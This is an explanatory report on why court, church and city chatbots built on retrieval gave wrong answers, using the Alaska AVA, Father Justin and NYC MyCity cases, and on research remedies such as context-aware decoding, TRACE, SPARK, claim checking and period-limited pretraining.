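Most of what the public knows about the mistakes of chatbots built by courts, churches and cities comes from journalists and the people who tested the chatbots. To trace a wrong answer to its source, an investigator would need to know whether the approved texts contained the right answer, whether the search could have found it, and whether the general model would have made the same mistake on its own. News reports seldom establish any of this, but they make some explanations more likely than others.

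### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Court System wanted a low-cost version of its family law helpline, whose staff explain procedures to callers for free. For this purpose, Tom Martin, a lawyer who founded the legal AI company LawDroid, built the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions about probate. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) provided the first grant. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), the team expected the work to take three months, but it took well over a year.

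During testing, the team asked AVA, "Where do I get legal help?" It told them to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant on the project, said the team "had trouble with hallucinations, regardless of the model", although the chatbot was supposed to use only its knowledge base.

NBC News does not say whether the court's probate pages list places to get legal help, or which passages the search returned. The question doesn't mention probate, so a search for passages with a similar meaning would have had little to match. If the search returned only pages about forms and deadlines, AVA should have declined to answer, but it gave an answer those pages didn't contain.

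The law school probably came from the general model, because a court is unlikely to publish advice about a school that doesn't exist, while "ask a local law school" is sensible advice in most other states. The model might even answer correctly if asked directly whether Alaska has a law school, since a model can state a fact correctly and still give general advice that contradicts it. A closed-book test would therefore have to repeat the tester's original question.

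There are at least two other explanations. NBC News reports that Martin worked to keep AVA to the court's probate documents "rather than conducting wider web searches". If an early version could search the web, it may have found the law school on a web page during the conversation. Or the model may have misread a court page that mentioned graduates of a school in another state.

The general model could still be at fault even though changing it did not solve the problem, because general models share many of their errors and every model the team tried would have faced the same gaps in the court's pages. Souza's phrase "regardless of the model" also described hallucinations in general, so it doesn't mean that every model invented a law school.

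Early versions of AVA also offered condolences, and testers objected that everyone in their lives was already telling them they were sorry for their loss. The team removed the condolences. This habit is unlikely to have come from pages about court forms. It may have come from the vendor's post-training, which commonly teaches a model to respond to grief with sympathy, or from the team's own instructions, because the court wanted AVA to resemble a human helper. Martin told NBC News that models differ in something like personality, and that some "want to prove that they're the smartest guy in the room" while others follow rules well.

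To check AVA's accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions about probate, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car to a new owner. According to the website of Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, team members put each question to AVA, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then adjusted the chatbot. Checking all 91 by hand took too long, so they cut the list to 16 questions according to NBC News, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage. The short list mixed questions AVA had got wrong, complicated ones, and basic ones that users would probably ask often.

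A short list like this is useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old mistake, but it is too short to establish that mistakes are rare. If the 16 questions were a random sample of what users ask, AVA could have an error rate of 17% and still answer all of them correctly about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). With 91 questions, the corresponding error rate would be about 3%. The real list was not random, and LawDroid had already adjusted AVA in response to some of the questions, so a perfect score would be even weaker evidence that mistakes are rare. Neither account gives AVA's actual score.

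AVA launched in January 2026 with a narrower purpose than the court had first planned. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the team was no longer confident that a chatbot could do what the staff at its self-help centre do, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The Alaska Court System tells users that AVA provides information only from the court's webpages, but that it may make mistakes and they should check its answers against the linked pages. The court keeps transcripts of the conversations and may ask outside organisations to audit them and publish a report, which could provide the error rate that the testing did not.

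### A priest who approved of Gatorade

Catholic Answers, a nonprofit that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched "Father Justin", a chatbot presented as an animated priest, on 23 April 2024. It was meant to answer questions using the organisation's library of articles, talks and tracts. A journalist from the Catholic news site The Pillar asked whether it was acceptable to baptise a baby with the sports drink Gatorade in an emergency. The chatbot said yes, although Catholic baptism requires water. It also responded to the journalist's confession by setting a penance and reciting the words of absolution, which only a real priest can give.

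The two errors probably have different causes. The absolution follows easily from the character that Catholic Answers wrote. Jon Sorensen, its chief operating officer, told The Pillar that the chatbot had a backstory, partly because a well-developed character helps to keep it within limits. Father Justin said he had been a priest for 25 years and belonged to the Diocese of Assisi. Sorensen thought that "probably a lot" of this was written in advance. Gina Christian (2024), in *Catholic Answers 'no less resolved' to use AI after 'Father Justin' brouhaha*, reports that the character began as a Franciscan friar called Brother Geppetto, and that the designers kept his backdrop, the basilica in Assisi, when they made him a parish priest. The claim about the diocese may therefore be left over from the friar's story rather than invented by the general model.

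A model told to play a priest starts from a false premise. Even a perfect search of the library might not have helped, because an article explaining that only priests can absolve sins would not stop a character who says he is a priest. The general model probably contributed information about how a confession goes and a tendency to play along. Asking the same model to hear a confession without the character would help separate the effect of the character from that of the general model. Catholic Answers came close to creating this test a day after the launch, when it replaced the priest with a layman called "just Justin", but neither news report says whether Justin still gave absolution.

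The written character does much less to explain the Gatorade answer, since a real priest would have said no. An apologetics library very likely covers the need for water, though perhaps without mentioning sports drinks. The word "emergency" could have led the search to articles about emergency baptism, which anyone may perform, even someone who isn't Catholic. From such an article, the model might have wrongly inferred that the Church is also flexible about the liquid used. Alternatively, the search may have returned nothing useful, and the model may have guessed an answer that agreed with the question.

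The general model might not have made this mistake on its own, since the need for water is a well-known point of doctrine. If it would have answered correctly, then the retrieved articles or the instructions made the answer worse.

Catholic Answers had tested the chatbot for six months with thousands of people, according to Sorensen. Developers also gave it questions from callers to the organisation's radio show, and found that its answers differed from the hosts' but were still accurate. Radio callers are unlikely to ask a host for absolution, so the tests seem to have checked the chatbot's knowledge of doctrine more thoroughly than its behaviour in character.

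Christopher Check, the organisation's president, told Christian that some users were deliberately trying to trick the chatbot, and that one who succeeded had a substantial background in AI. Screenshots on social media may therefore misrepresent the chatbot's usual accuracy. Trickery does not explain the answers that The Pillar received, because the journalist had simply asked for absolution and asked about Gatorade. Neither report names the general model or gives a cause for either error, and Catholic Answers appears never to have published an explanation.

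### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help people start and run businesses. The New York City Mayor's Office (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, the nonprofit news outlet The Markup reported in an investigation, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, that the chatbot often misstated the law. Soon afterwards, 21st Century Chronicle reported that it had also given an outdated minimum wage.

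| What the chatbot told users | The actual rule |
| --- | --- |
| Landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance | They must, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| A restaurant may refuse cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |
| Employers may take workers' tips | They may not, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| A landlord may lock out a tenant | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
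| Landlords may charge any rent | The city's many rent-stabilised homes have limits |
| Funeral homes may conceal their prices | The Federal Trade Commission forbids it |
| The minimum wage is $15 an hour | It rose to $16 in 2024 |

Quartz noted that the first answer contradicts the city's own website, which lists discrimination against tenants over a lawful source of income, including rental assistance, as illegal since 2008. But that website is much larger than the set of business pages the chatbot was meant to use. The rule on vouchers may have been missing from those pages, especially since it concerns housing. If so, the chatbot should have declined the question.

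City officials seem to have recognised this problem. In October 2024, Alex Foard of the city's Office of Technology and Innovation told a council hearing that changes to the chatbot had reduced cases of "information given when it should not have been given", which Foard called one of the key issues (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). Foard had no figures for the reduction and could not say what data the chatbot was using, though it was supposed to draw its business answers only from an approved set.

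Some of the errors may reflect what a general model learned from text about the United States as a whole. Federal law generally allows landlords to refuse housing vouchers and shops to refuse cash, so New York's stricter rules are exceptions. A model with a strong prior for the national rule could have given that rule when it lacked the city's, or even when a city page contradicted it.

The funeral answer does not fit this explanation, because the rule it got wrong is national. The answer about tips could be a misreading of a page explaining that tips can count towards the minimum wage. The $15 wage was correct when the chatbot launched, so it could have come from an old copy of a city page, in which case the answer matched the corpus but the corpus was out of date. It could equally have come from the general model's older training text.

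The chatbot once correctly told a reporter from The Markup that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely, the probability of ten wrong ones in a row would have been about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). The chatbot therefore had a fairly stable tendency to answer "no". A strong prior would produce this pattern, but so would a search that kept returning the same unhelpful page. The Markup also found that the chatbot often gave no links with its answers, so users had no page to check.

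New York City changed the general model beneath its chatbot. *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, lists the model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, running on Microsoft's cloud service. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) records an upgrade to GPT-4o. Comparing the chatbot's answers before and after the upgrade would not show how much the old model contributed to its errors, because the city had also improved some answers and, as The Markup reports in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), appeared to have limited the questions that the chatbot would answer.

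Beagle Plus is a legal chatbot in British Columbia. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that it was 70% accurate with GPT-3.5 and 90% accurate with GPT-4, so the newer model apparently removed two thirds of the errors. A second article from the Cyberjustice Laboratory attributes the same improvement to GPT-4o. Beagle Plus had also repeated the common false belief that private car sales are always final. This error looks inherited, because an approved legal source is unlikely to contain such a claim, while ordinary web text probably contains it often. Researchers would still need to see the passages the model received to rule out a misreading.

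By 2025, refusals were a major problem for New York's chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the city's own review, in which the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. When auditors asked about disposing of a restaurant's trash, the chatbot replied that it only had information on city government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but it did for a "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

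The sensitivity to word order and capital letters may come from the search, or from a filter that decides which questions are in scope. The general model could also have contributed, since its answers can vary between attempts. These failures look different from the confident false statements of 2024. The auditors also tested some questions from the earlier news reports but did not publish separate results for them, so it is unclear whether the upgraded chatbot still gave the wrong answer about vouchers.

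New York City claimed that its chatbot was more than 95% accurate and almost never hallucinated. The city counted any answer based on content outside the approved business and city-service pages as a hallucination, so its claim would mean that the chatbot almost never filled gaps with outside content, which is how it could inherit errors from the general model. But the New York City Comptroller questioned whether the city's weekly reports were reliable. The August 2025 report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had easily found some. The auditors also objected that the city had calculated accuracy from the prompts it had recorded instead of from all the questions users had asked. Using all questions gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for that month.

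In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. The Markup reported that the city had taken it down by 4 February. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) confirms that the chatbot was still running on GPT-4o when it closed that month.

### What incident reports can establish

One well-documented wrong answer is enough to disprove a promise that a chatbot will only repeat approved information. The three cases disprove it for a court, a religious organisation and a city government. They also expose failures that an operator's own tests can miss. For example, a test of doctrinal knowledge would not include a request for absolution.

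Reported failures cannot show how often chatbots fail, because journalists look for errors, social media users share the strangest ones, and correct answers go unreported. User ratings don't show this either. In July and August 2025, people asked MyCity more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 users rated the answers. The 50 negative ratings made up 71% of the ratings but only about 2% of the questions. Neither percentage is an error rate, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, and many people who received a wrong answer may not have realised it.

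Incident reports are even weaker evidence about causes. The invented Alaskan law school looks most like an inherited error, but the public record does not rule out a web search or a misread page as the source. The published accounts of AVA, Father Justin and MyCity do not include the full instructions and retrieved passages behind any of the wrong answers they describe, so outsiders cannot give the same inputs to a different model and compare its answers.

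## Trials of remedies

Researchers who control a general model can get more direct evidence than news reports provide about whether its memory causes errors. They reduce the model's reliance on memory, keep the question and document the same, and count how many errors disappear. If many do, memory was probably causing them. But a remedy may also make the model read the document more accurately or put its answers in the form a test expects, and errors that disappear for those reasons were not inherited.

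### Subtracting the prior

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many the country had won, LLaMA still answered "Two". Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each word, once with the document and once without it, and combines the two scores:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

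The operator chooses α. At α = 0 the model writes as usual, and raising α favours words that the document made more probable over those it made less probable.

In the earlier example of the invented probate court, the model's prior favours "30" over "45" by 99 to 1, while the evidence from the court's page favours "45" by 20 to 1. Only the difference between their scores matters, so the score of "45" can stay at 0.

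| | Score of "30" | Score of "45" | Probability of "30" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the page | 4.6 | 0 | 99% |
| With the page | 1.6 | 0 | 83% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 53% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | −1.4 | 0 | 20% |

In the last row, the new score of "30" is 2 × 1.6 − 4.6, or −1.4, so the model now favours the court's answer. Two independent documents would have had the same effect, because the formula amounts to

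resulting odds = prior odds ÷ (weight of the document)^(1 + α)

The method therefore counts the document more than once but doesn't remove the prior. At α = 1, a prior stronger than 400 to 1 would still outweigh the document. The method also doesn't prevent gap-filling. A page with no bearing on what to bring to the bank has a weight of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power, so, as Shi and colleagues note, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged whatever the value of α.

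They tested the method on passages in which Longpre and colleagues had swapped the names. A LLaMA model with 30 billion weights gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with normal decoding and 37.7% with the correction, which suggests that it had been answering from memory on many of the passages. But the correction also raised its score on the original passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%, where its memory would seldom have contradicted the text. Some of the gain must therefore have another cause, such as closer attention to the passage. FLAN-T5, a model with 11 billion weights already trained to follow instructions, gained only 4.1 points on the swapped passages and lost 3 on the original ones.

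The gains are also modest in more recent models. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested context-aware decoding on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The models' average score rose from 60.3 to 68.1 on passages that contradict what models usually know, but fell from 74.7 to 72.6 on ordinary passages, where the method made 7.1% of previously correct answers wrong. With the same average effects, the method would improve a court's chatbot overall only if more than about 21% of the relevant passages contradicted what the model had learned (2.1 ÷ (2.1 + 7.8)). A court could estimate that share by asking the model its questions without the passages.

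Lee and colleagues reduced the side effects by comparing the normal prompt with two altered ones. One included an instruction to ignore the passage and answer from the model's own knowledge, and the other replaced the passage with an unrelated one. This raised the score by 7.2 points on contradicting passages and by 0.8 on ordinary ones. When the passage lacked the answer and the model was supposed to reply "unknown", it did so 50.0% of the time, up from 44.1%, so it probably still often filled the gap from its own knowledge.

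Context-aware decoding can also damage an answer without bringing back the model's memorised one. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified the facts that each of four models got wrong from memory, then gave the models correct documents for those facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 89.5% of these questions correctly with normal decoding, but only 25.8% with context-aware decoding. It often stopped too early, giving "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming", whereas Llama 3 ran on and copied whole sentences. Context-aware decoding had also amplified small changes in the probability of stopping.

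Differences in scoring probably explain at least part of why one 2026 study found a gain and the other a collapse. Jiang and colleagues required an exact match, while Lee and colleagues gave partial credit on most of their tests. The models also differed, since Lee and colleagues used only models with chat training. Both studies set the strength of the correction at α = 1, so it doesn't explain the different results.

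Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation for each word. The method also needs the model's scores, and Jiang and colleagues point out that services which return only text, such as those for GPT-4 and Claude, don't supply them. Many institutions rent their general model from such a service, so they could not use this remedy.

### Training a model to choose between sources

Another approach is to train the model on cases where a document conflicts with its memory, so that it learns when to follow each. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) introduced TRACE, which draws its training examples from debates between models. The model being trained answers a question with a document in its context. A stronger model criticises the answer, and a third decides when to end the debate, which lasts at most five rounds. TRACE collects the right and wrong answers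 from these debates, then fine-tunes the first model with LoRA to make the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. After training, the model answers without the other two.

The table gives the ranges of true answers from Qwen2.5-7B across three sets of questions.

| | No document | Document, no training | Ordinary fine-tuning | TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct document | 25–32% | 66–74% | 72–78% | 87–91% |
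| Wrong document | 26–32% | 8–13% | 21–25% | 37–48% |

The first row matters most for a court with accurate pages. Before training, the model failed on at least a quarter of the questions even with a correct document, and TRACE removed more than half of those failures on average. Not all of the failures were inherited, though. Huang and colleagues noticed that models trained on conflicts often began the right answer and stopped, writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom", so they added a penalty for stopping early. Without it, the scores with correct documents were only 83–86%.

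The second row is harder to interpret. With wrong documents, TRACE gave more true answers than the untrained model did with no document, so it must have done more than preserve what the model had already learned. The false passages may have contained clues to the truth, or the training may have taught the model how to phrase its answers.

A higher score in that row also means less faithful answers, so this training could teach a church's chatbot to favour its own memory over the church's texts. TRACE also doesn't teach a model to decline to answer, because the researchers left out every example in which neither the document nor the model's memory supported the right answer. The training ran on consumer graphics cards, so it is fairly cheap, but a court would need questions with known answers, paired with both true and false documents.

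SPARK, from June 2026, is a more direct test of whether stored knowledge causes the errors. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, left the general model's weights frozen and put an adjustable gate on each feed-forward network, the part of a layer often described as a store of facts. The layer then computes

new state = old state + g × the feed-forward network's contribution

The gate g varies between 0 and 2 depending on what the model is processing. At g = 1 the layer works as before. Lower values weaken the network's contribution and higher ones strengthen it. The gates make up less than 0.01% of the model's weights. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct and properly formatted answers. In about half of the examples the document was right and the model's memory wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

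Results for Qwen3-8B on six sets of questions suggest that feed-forward memory does not cause most errors made with correct documents. If it did, the gates should have learned to turn it down in those cases, raising scores. When the model's memory was wrong and the document right, scores changed by between -0.6 and +1.3 points, although they ranged from about 48 to 81 out of 100 and so had plenty of room to improve. When the memory was right and the document wrong, scores rose by 8.2 to 14.3 points.

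Most of the remaining errors in that case may have been misreadings, or answers phrased differently from the reference, which this scoring penalises. The wrong answer might also come from attention heads, which the gates don't control and where Jin and colleagues located much of the conflict. Or the gates may have been unable to identify the correct source, since their training rewarded relying on memory about half the time. SPARK's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they provide little evidence that muting stored facts would fix a chatbot whose documents are accurate.

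Part of SPARK's overall improvement had nothing to do with conflicts. On three of the question sets, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9 before training and 69.1 afterwards. When training rewarded only correct formatting, it reached 65.2, more than half of the gain. SPARK reduced general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model fell from 60.2% to 59.0% and the larger one by 0.1 points, while ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights lowered the score by up to 5.1 points.

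Researchers in this area often count resistance to bad documents as success. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, for example, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the model signals about whether the document is relevant, whether it is factually consistent and whether the model could answer alone. They report that misleading documents then overrode the model's memory 29.3 percentage points less often. For a curated corpus, the opposite error, in which the model's memory overrides a correct document, matters more.

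### Checking each claim after writing

An operator can check a model's answers for inherited errors after they are written, rather than trying to prevent the errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, using four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions with no guideline in its context. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into separate claims, compared each general claim with five passages from the guidelines, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and the cycle could repeat up to three times. With four versions of the search and three runs of each, the study produced 1,920 checked answers.

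GPT-5.4 wrote its first drafts without documents, so neither the corpus nor the search could have caused the errors in them. A doctor confirmed 59 distinct errors, most of them small. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a threshold or a dose, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six were citations to a part of a guideline that doesn't contain the cited information. A reader would have trouble spotting most of the errors without the guideline open.

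The checker had trouble too. The researchers audited all 606 claims that it refuted in the first round.

| Result of the audit | Refuted claims |
| --- | --- |
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 |
| The claim is right according to another source, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

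Fewer than half of the checker's objections were correct, so counting them all as errors would have about doubled the number of errors reported. The checker is itself a general model, so some of its mistakes may come from its own memory, though the audit didn't examine this. A single run found only 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, while three runs together found 71% to 80%.

After the rewriting, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained real errors that the checker flagged. These answers had 49 such errors in total, 17 of them introduced by the rewriting. Rewriting can introduce an error when the checker rejects a correct claim and the writer changes it. Overall, the number of erroneous claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold because they compare the 284 claims at the start with the 32 answers at the end.

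The 1.7% also leaves out every error that the checker accepted. To estimate those, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the estimated error rate was 3.2% of accepted claims (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Answers averaged about 7.4 accepted claims each, so if the errors fell at random, about 21% of answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.968^7.4), with an interval of about 5% to 40%. On this estimate, undetected errors are a much bigger problem than the ones the system failed to repair.

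A second checker could find some of the wrong claims that the first checker accepted. GPT-5.4, given the same passages, disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and the doctor found three of those 11 to be wrong. Of 89 claims that both checkers accepted, only two were wrong. An institution with little time for human review could therefore start with the claims that two checkers disagree on. Repeated checks are also affordable, since each checked answer cost less than two cents.

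This system wouldn't stop gap-filling, because it rewrites only claims that the guidelines refute and leaves in those it can't verify. The probate chatbot's unsupported advice about what to bring to the bank would stay in the answer. The court could instead delete every claim that its pages don't support, but a checker this unreliable would also delete some correct ones. The study also had no comparison group in which GPT-5.4 received the guidelines before writing, so it doesn't show whether checking afterwards works better than ordinary retrieval.

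### Obeying a document that is wrong

Context-aware decoding and claim checking both depend on the documents being right. Suppose the probate wait is now 60 days but the court's page still gives 45. If the model has learned the new rule, context-aware decoding would push it back towards 45, and a claim checker would flag "60 days" as an error to be rewritten. In the cardiology study, 37 of the refuted claims followed a different version of the guideline from the one in the corpus. Correcting such claims helps if the corpus has the newer version, but does harm if it has the older one.

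Jiang and colleagues measured how often models kept a correct answer from memory when the document was wrong. The four models did so in only 1.0% to 5.3% of cases with normal decoding, and in 0.3% to 0.8% with context-aware decoding. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested a similar kind of subtraction on questions about images. The method beat most earlier decoding methods when the search found good passages, but it too did much worse as the quality of the passages fell.

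Jiang and colleagues propose a method that compares, at each word, how confident the model is with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, the method strengthens the document's influence, and otherwise it shifts the output back towards the model's prior. When the prior was right and the document wrong, the four models answered correctly in 16% to 33% of cases. With a right document and a wrong prior, three of the four did 2 to 4 points worse than with normal decoding, although Llama 3 improved from 59.5% to 75.0%. The method also treats confidence as a sign of truth, so a clearly written but outdated page could still override the prior.

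A broader comparison, *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found the same trade-off when it tested seven remedies across 11 models. On one-sentence facts, several remedies made models follow a contradicting document almost every time, but the gains were much smaller on more realistic questions and fact-checking tasks. One remedy, disabling the attention heads that Jin and colleagues had linked to memory, helped when a document contradicted the model's prior but hurt when the document was irrelevant. Averaged over all kinds of document, the remedies changed the results very little. Well-chosen prompts had steadier effects than most of the other methods and required fewer resources, although Ren's experience in Zanzibar shows that a prompt can also replace refusals with unsupported additions.

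Pham Van and Tran's system lets an operator who knows how reliable the documents are choose whether the chatbot follows them or the general model. If a court's chatbot follows the documents, it will give more wrong answers the more pages the court forgets to update and the more often the search returns the wrong page.

### Models without the general web

The remedies so far leave the general model's training unchanged. A more drastic option is to train a model that never learned from the open web. In 2020, Gu, Tinn and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from scratch on abstracts of biomedical papers. It did better on biomedical tasks than similar models that had started from general text, but it was built to classify text and pick out terms, and could not hold a conversation. BloombergGPT, a 2023 model with 50 billion weights, could generate text, but nearly half of its training text was general,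 even though Bloomberg had about 363 billion tokens of financial text.

Some recent models are trained on text limited by date instead of subject. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented talkie in April 2026, a model with 13 billion weights trained only on English text published before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) puts talkie's training text at 260 billion tokens, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, 80 billion tokens of training text and cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. The developers wanted to study history, forecasting and how models generalise, but their work also shows what it takes to keep a body of knowledge out of a model.

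Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of text. Talkie's training text is about 65,000 times as large as a court's self-help pages, which contain 4 million tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* trained Polish models on 3.1 billion words from before 1918, and its base model can only continue a text, not follow instructions. A court's own pages contain far too little text to train a useful chatbot. The court would have to add other text, and the model would again contain information that the court had not approved.

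Even with 260 billion tokens of training data, Talkie is less capable than current general models. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, so it should suit Talkie. Recent general models scored above 90% on knowledge questions and on filling in missing passages. Talkie did not do well when it had to write its own answers, and its chat version seemed to have trouble following the instructions for the fill-in questions. It was better at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting, where it beat the other models with public weights as well as GPT-4o. A model can therefore be good at imitating a period's texts and still be poor at answering questions about them.

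Later knowledge can also leak into such a corpus. A library catalogue may list an 1890 novel with a 1960 introduction under 1890 only, and the introduction would then bring in 70 years of later knowledge. Old books also have to go through text-recognition software. *Time Machine Experiments* explains that Talkie's developers used conventional software because the newest kind, which uses a modern language model, can insert present-day facts into old pages.

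Chat training can also bring in modern influences. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' own page, Talkie learned to converse from question-and-answer pairs taken from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. The developers then trained it further with a language model as judge. If that judge was a modern model, its preferences could have passed on some modern manners or assumptions, even if it wrote none of Talkie's answers.

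Prediction tests suggest that the barrier mostly works. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a similar model called TypewriterLM, measured how many bits each model needs to encode a byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Talkie needed 1.138 bits per byte for text from before its cut-off date and 1.605 for later text, an increase of 41%. Llama 3.1, which has a 2023 cut-off, showed almost the same increase. Such an average can reveal a large leak but cannot detect a few hundred misdated pages.

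Excluding the modern web from training also doesn't give a model sound beliefs. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares Talkie to a well-read gentleman of the high imperial era who is "full of bad ideas". Like any other model, Talkie has a prior, which comes from the books and newspapers of its period. If a modern court used a chatbot built on Talkie, its inherited errors would include treating the law of the 1920s as current.

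Prompting can't replace such training. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events, especially when a question relates to them only indirectly. Talkie's developers have also trained a modern version with the same architecture and amount of computation. Researchers could give both models the same documents and questions about events after 1930. If only the modern model contradicted the documents or added to them, the difference would come from what it had learned in training. This would test inheritance much more directly than swapping one company's model for another's.

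A less extreme approach keeps the general web but removes one subject from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. To test whether the effect would last, they fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still resisted learning the subject, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

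The filtered models could still use information on the missing subject when it was in their context. This was a weakness for the study's purpose, because a user with a search tool could fill the gap, but it would help a court. A model pretrained without web pages about probate would be unlikely to answer "30 days", but could still use the "45 days" on the court's page. The court would need retrieval to supply its rules, because fine-tuning on its 4 million tokens would probably not fill a gap that remained after fine-tuning on 300 million.

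Only an organisation that can afford to pretrain a model could do this, and the study didn't measure how faithfully the filtered models reported the documents they received. A filter would also miss some sources of error. It could remove most pages about small estates, but not the everyday sense of "personal property", which appears in many texts unrelated to probate.
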